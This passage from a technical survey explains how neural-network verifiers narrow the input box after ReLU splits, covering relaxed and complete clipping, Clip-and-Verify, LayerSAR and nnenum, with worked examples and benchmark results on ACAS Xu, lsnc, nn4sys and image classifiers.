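Bunel and colleagues had noted that a neuron split may not improve the bounds in earlier layers. Clipping can improve them, because it uses the split's condition to shrink the input box. In the four-neuron example, CROWN gives the second-layer neuron $z_5 = h_1 - h_4 + 1$ the lower function $0.5x_1 + x_2 + 1$ on the whole square. In the inactive case this function must be at most zero, which shrinks the square to $-1 \le x_1 \le 0$ and $-1 \le x_2 \le -0.5$. On this box, the ReLUs of $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z_4$ are all inactive. Since $h_4$ is then zero and $h_1$ is never negative, $z_5$ is at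 least 1, which contradicts the inactive case. The verifier can therefore conclude that the ReLU of $z_5$ is active on the whole square. Neither interval arithmetic nor CROWN could prove this without a split.

### When the smallest box is the old one

A neuron split often does not shrink the input box. In the diagonal example, the condition $y - x \le 0$ cuts the unit square into two triangles, and the smallest box around either triangle is the whole square.

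Suppose a first-layer ReLU has the range $l$ to $u$ and all $n$ inputs contribute equally to it, so each accounts for $(u - l)/n$ of the range. By the side-length formula, setting the ReLU to inactive shrinks the box only if $-l$ is less than $(u - l)/n$, which means the negative part must be less than $1/n$ of the range. This threshold is half of the range with two inputs, a fifth with five and about 0.13% with 784. With two or more equally contributing inputs, at most one of the two cases (active or inactive) can shrink the box.

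Relaxed clipping therefore has much the same weakness as input splits, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it can become less effective when there are many inputs. For image classifiers, they also use complete clipping, which does not need the box to shrink.

### Complete clipping

Complete clipping computes the bound of a hidden neuron on only those inputs that satisfy the condition. For an upper bound on $z$, it uses the fact that

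$$z \;\le\; z - \beta\,(g \cdot x + h) \qquad \text{for every } \beta \ge 0$$

whenever $g \cdot x + h \le 0$. If $z$ is linear in the inputs, so is the right-hand side, and the range formula gives its maximum over the whole box. If $z$ is not linear, the verifier uses its linear upper function instead. Every choice of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier looks for the lowest.

In the two-ReLU example above, the condition is $z_1 \le 0$ and the expression is

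$$z_2 - \beta z_1 = (5 - \beta)x_1 + (7\beta - 1)x_2 - 7 - 6\beta.$$

| $\beta$ | Upper bound on $z_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1/7 | 1.86 |
| 5 | −3 |

The bound is piecewise linear in $\beta$, with breakpoints where the coefficient of an input is zero, here at 1/7 and 5. The best $\beta$ must be one of these breakpoints or zero. Complete clipping sorts the breakpoints and finds the one where the bound stops falling, which takes time roughly proportional to $n \log n$. The result, −3, is exact. Relaxed clipping gave only −19/7 (about −2.71) because it combined $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 5/7$, a point that violates the condition.

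Complete clipping also handles the diagonal example with two identical copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. If the verifier sets one copy to inactive, choosing $\beta = 1$ makes the expression for the other copy zero everywhere, so that copy is inactive too, even though the box has not changed.

With several conditions, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time, holding the others fixed. The bound is always valid but may not be the tightest. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from −1 to 1, and the conditions are $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.5$ and $x_2 - x_1 \le 0.5$. Adding them gives $x_2 \le 0.5$. But each condition alone allows $x_2 = 1$, and raising either multiplier from zero by itself makes the bound worse, so the method stops at an upper bound of 1 on $x_2$.

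In practice the loss seems small. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, on one hard ACAS Xu problem. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round with an average error of 0.00085, while Gurobi, stopped after 10 iterations, took 2.47 seconds with an average error of 0.0007.

After each neuron split, VeriStable uses linear programming to look for the same dependencies. Duong and colleagues report that it solved 12 times as many problems as its predecessor, NeuralSAT. Stabilization accounts for only part of this gain, because VeriStable also searches branches in parallel and sometimes restarts the search.

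### Clipping with the output bound

A verifier that splits only the input has no ReLU conditions to clip the box with, but it can use the output bound. When bound propagation fails to prove that $F$ is positive on a box, it still produces a linear function that lies below $F$. The property holds wherever this function is positive, so the verifier can clip the box to the inputs where the function is at most zero.

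Clipping can replace input splits. In the introductory example, the task was to prove that $f = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ stays below 1.25 on the square from −1 to 1. The relaxation gave $f \le 1 - x_2/2$, which proves the property for every $x_2 > -0.5$. Clipping removes that three-quarters of the square. On the remaining strip, $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.5 to 2. With $\alpha = 2/5$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$, the relaxation gives $f \le 0.4 - 0.8x_2$, which is at most 1.2. This completes the proof without any splits, whereas the earlier proof needed two.

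Clip-and-Verify splits the box, then clips each half with the parent's condition. Zhou and colleagues found that this usually removes more than clipping the parent does. In the next round, the verifier can reuse this condition for complete clipping of the hidden neurons.

### Results with input splits

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping with input splits on three benchmarks from the verification competition: ACAS Xu, lsnc (neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks for tasks in computer systems). The times cover only the problems each version verified.

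| Benchmark | Version | Subproblems | Reduction | Time (seconds) | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | No clipping | 7,154,387 | – | 281 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 2,557,715 | 64.2% | 150 | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1,533,068 | 78.6% | 169 | 139 |
| lsnc | No clipping | 142,293,985 | – | 115 | 40 |
| lsnc | Relaxed | 66,412,652 | 53.3% | 98 | 40 |
| lsnc | Complete | 5,334,421 | 96.3% | 84 | 40 |
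| nn4sys | No clipping | 4,440,252 | – | 1,581 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Relaxed | 2,300,894 | 48.2% | 1,166 | 194 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2,141,288 | 51.8% | 2,846 | 194 |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but each one took longer to solve. On lsnc, the verifier spent about 20 times as long per subproblem but had only 1/27 as many to solve, so the total time fell by a quarter. On nn4sys, it spent nearly four times as long per subproblem and had half as many, so the total time rose by 80%. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks.

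The 78.6% reduction on ACAS Xu depends heavily on one problem. Without clipping, that problem needed 5.5 million of the 7.2 million subproblems, and complete clipping cut this to 112,431. Another problem timed out without clipping but took 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. On the easier problems, complete clipping roughly halved the average number of subproblems, from 12,615 to 6,350, but the average time rose slightly, from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

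Clipping made the largest difference on properties that cover a wide range of states. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that neural controllers for a simulated quadrotor are stable. Without clipping, the verifier had not finished after three days. For the smaller of two regions of states, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. For the larger, only complete clipping finished, taking 29 hours.

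Zhou and colleagues counted subproblems and the bounds that clipping improved, but not the ReLUs it stabilized. In the proof that $f$ stays below 1.25, clipping removed the need for any split, yet both ReLUs stayed unstable. On one ACAS Xu problem, Clip-and-Verify tightened hidden bounds about 471 million times, but a tighter bound stabilizes a ReLU only if it reaches zero.

### Results with neuron splits

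For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues split neurons and took the clipping conditions from the ReLUs that the search had fixed. The table compares β-CROWN with and without clipping. The subproblem counts and times are averages over the properties each version verified, so the averages with clipping include some harder problems.

| Benchmark | Verified, without and with clipping | Subproblems, without and with clipping | Seconds, without and with clipping |
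|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 and 22 | 30,950 and 20,191 | 29.4 and 28.2 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 and 63 | 2,106 and 478 | 9.2 and 6.1 |
| cifar100 | 119 and 126 | 1,536 and 153 | 8.2 and 6.6 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 and 140 | 831 and 188 | 8.7 and 9.5 |

On cifar100, the number of subproblems fell by 90% but the time fell by only 19%. The gains in verified properties were modest, although clipping also helped BICCOS, a stronger verifier that adds further constraints learned during the search. BICCOS verified 121 properties on cifar100 without clipping and 131 with it.

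Complete clipping is too slow to apply to every neuron in a large network, so Clip-and-Verify ranks the unstable ReLUs with a score from BaBSR. The score multiplies the gap $-ul/(u-l)$ by an estimate of how strongly each ReLU affects the output bound.

| Neurons clipped per layer | Properties verified | Average subproblems | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 |
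| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 |
| All unstable ReLUs | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 |

Clipping every unstable ReLU left the fewest subproblems but took almost twice as long as clipping 20 per layer and caused one timeout. But on lsnc, Clip-and-Verify ran faster the more neurons it clipped. In a separate lsnc test, clipping all of them reduced the total time from 13.4 to 7.7 seconds.

### LayerSAR and the first unstable layer

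Before Clip-and-Verify, *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) described LayerSAR, a verifier that also narrows the box after a neuron split. LayerSAR always splits a ReLU from the first layer that still has unstable ones. All ReLUs in earlier layers are stable, so the pre-activation of the chosen ReLU is an exact linear function of the inputs. Each case of the split therefore gives an exact linear condition on the inputs, with no undecided region like the one DCut can leave.

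LayerSAR then narrows the box in these steps:

1. Add the new condition to the list of conditions from earlier splits and output bounds.
2. Solve two linear programs for each input, to find its smallest and largest value under all the conditions.
3. Run bound propagation on the resulting box.

LayerSAR always finds the smallest box because the linear programs use all conditions at once. In the example with two conditions, it would find the limit $x_2 \le 0.5$ that complete clipping missed.

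Every neuron split fixes at least one more ReLU in both subproblems. If $d$ ReLUs are unstable at the start, no branch of the search can be more than $d$ splits deep. Halving the input gives no such guarantee, as the diagonal example showed. However, neuron splitting can still produce up to $2^d$ subproblems.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the method by proving that the function $-\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 2y) + 1)$ is never positive when both inputs range from 0 to 1. This is obvious from the formula, but the linear upper bound, $-3x + 2y - 1$, reaches 1. A counterexample would need $-3x + 2y - 1 > 0$. LayerSAR splits on the inner ReLU, and the active case contradicts this condition. In the inactive case, the box shrinks to about $0 \le x \le 0.34$ and $0.5 \le y \le 1$, and the proof succeeds. The split was unnecessary here because the condition from the output bound already implies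 that $3x - 2y$ is below −1, so the inner ReLU must be inactive.

Tests on 180 ACAS Xu problems show how much LayerSAR depends on narrowing the box.

| Inputs narrowed after each split | Bounding runs | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,163,710 | 188 |
| Only the first | 1,478,722,370 | 436,330 |

When LayerSAR did not narrow any inputs, it failed to verify most of the properties. Every version used the same order of splits and the same bounding method, so this is strong evidence that a neuron split achieves much more when the verifier also narrows the box. But the benefit is probably smaller for other verifiers. LayerSAR's bound propagation starts from the box and ignores the list of conditions, so without a narrower box, each split fixes little beyond its own ReLU. β-CROWN does use the conditions when it bounds the output.

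LayerSAR solved all 180 problems, as did Venus, which took 15,189 seconds. Yin and colleagues also tested LayerSAR on MNIST, where narrowing every input requires solving 1,568 linear programs. It proved fewer true properties than its competitors at intermediate radii, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its looser bounds, but it was better at finding counterexamples at larger radii. To save time, LayerSAR can narrow the box once every few splits. On ACAS Xu, narrowing after every split was fastest for two of the four properties, and narrowing after every second split was fastest for the other two.

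### Fewer linear programs, but the same splits

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) narrows the box for a different reason. In the exact mode described there, the verifier, nnenum, follows the set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time and splits the set in two whenever a ReLU can switch within it. It stores the exact set as a list of linear conditions on the inputs, and can use linear programming to check whether the next ReLU can switch.

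To avoid most of these linear programs, nnenum also keeps a box around the exact set. If the range formula shows that a ReLU is stable on the box, nnenum doesn't need a linear program for that ReLU. If the box never shrank, it would soon be much larger than the exact set and nearly every range would cross zero, so nnenum narrows the box after each split.

Bak and colleagues compared two ways to shrink the input box. The first uses all the conditions and solves two linear programs per input, as LayerSAR does. The second uses only the newest condition and finds the smallest box geometrically, which is the same problem relaxed clipping solves. The second, simpler method gives looser boxes but was faster on ACAS Xu.

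In nnenum, a narrower box makes stable ReLUs quicker to find but does not reduce the number of splits, because the linear programs would have identified the same ReLUs anyway. On one ACAS Xu property, nnenum and NNV, an older verifier based on the same approach, both explored 338,600 activation patterns. nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576, although nnenum's other improvements also contributed to the difference. In a verifier that keeps its hidden bounds fixed, narrowing the box can also remove splits, because the verifier has no other way to detect that a ReLU has become stable.
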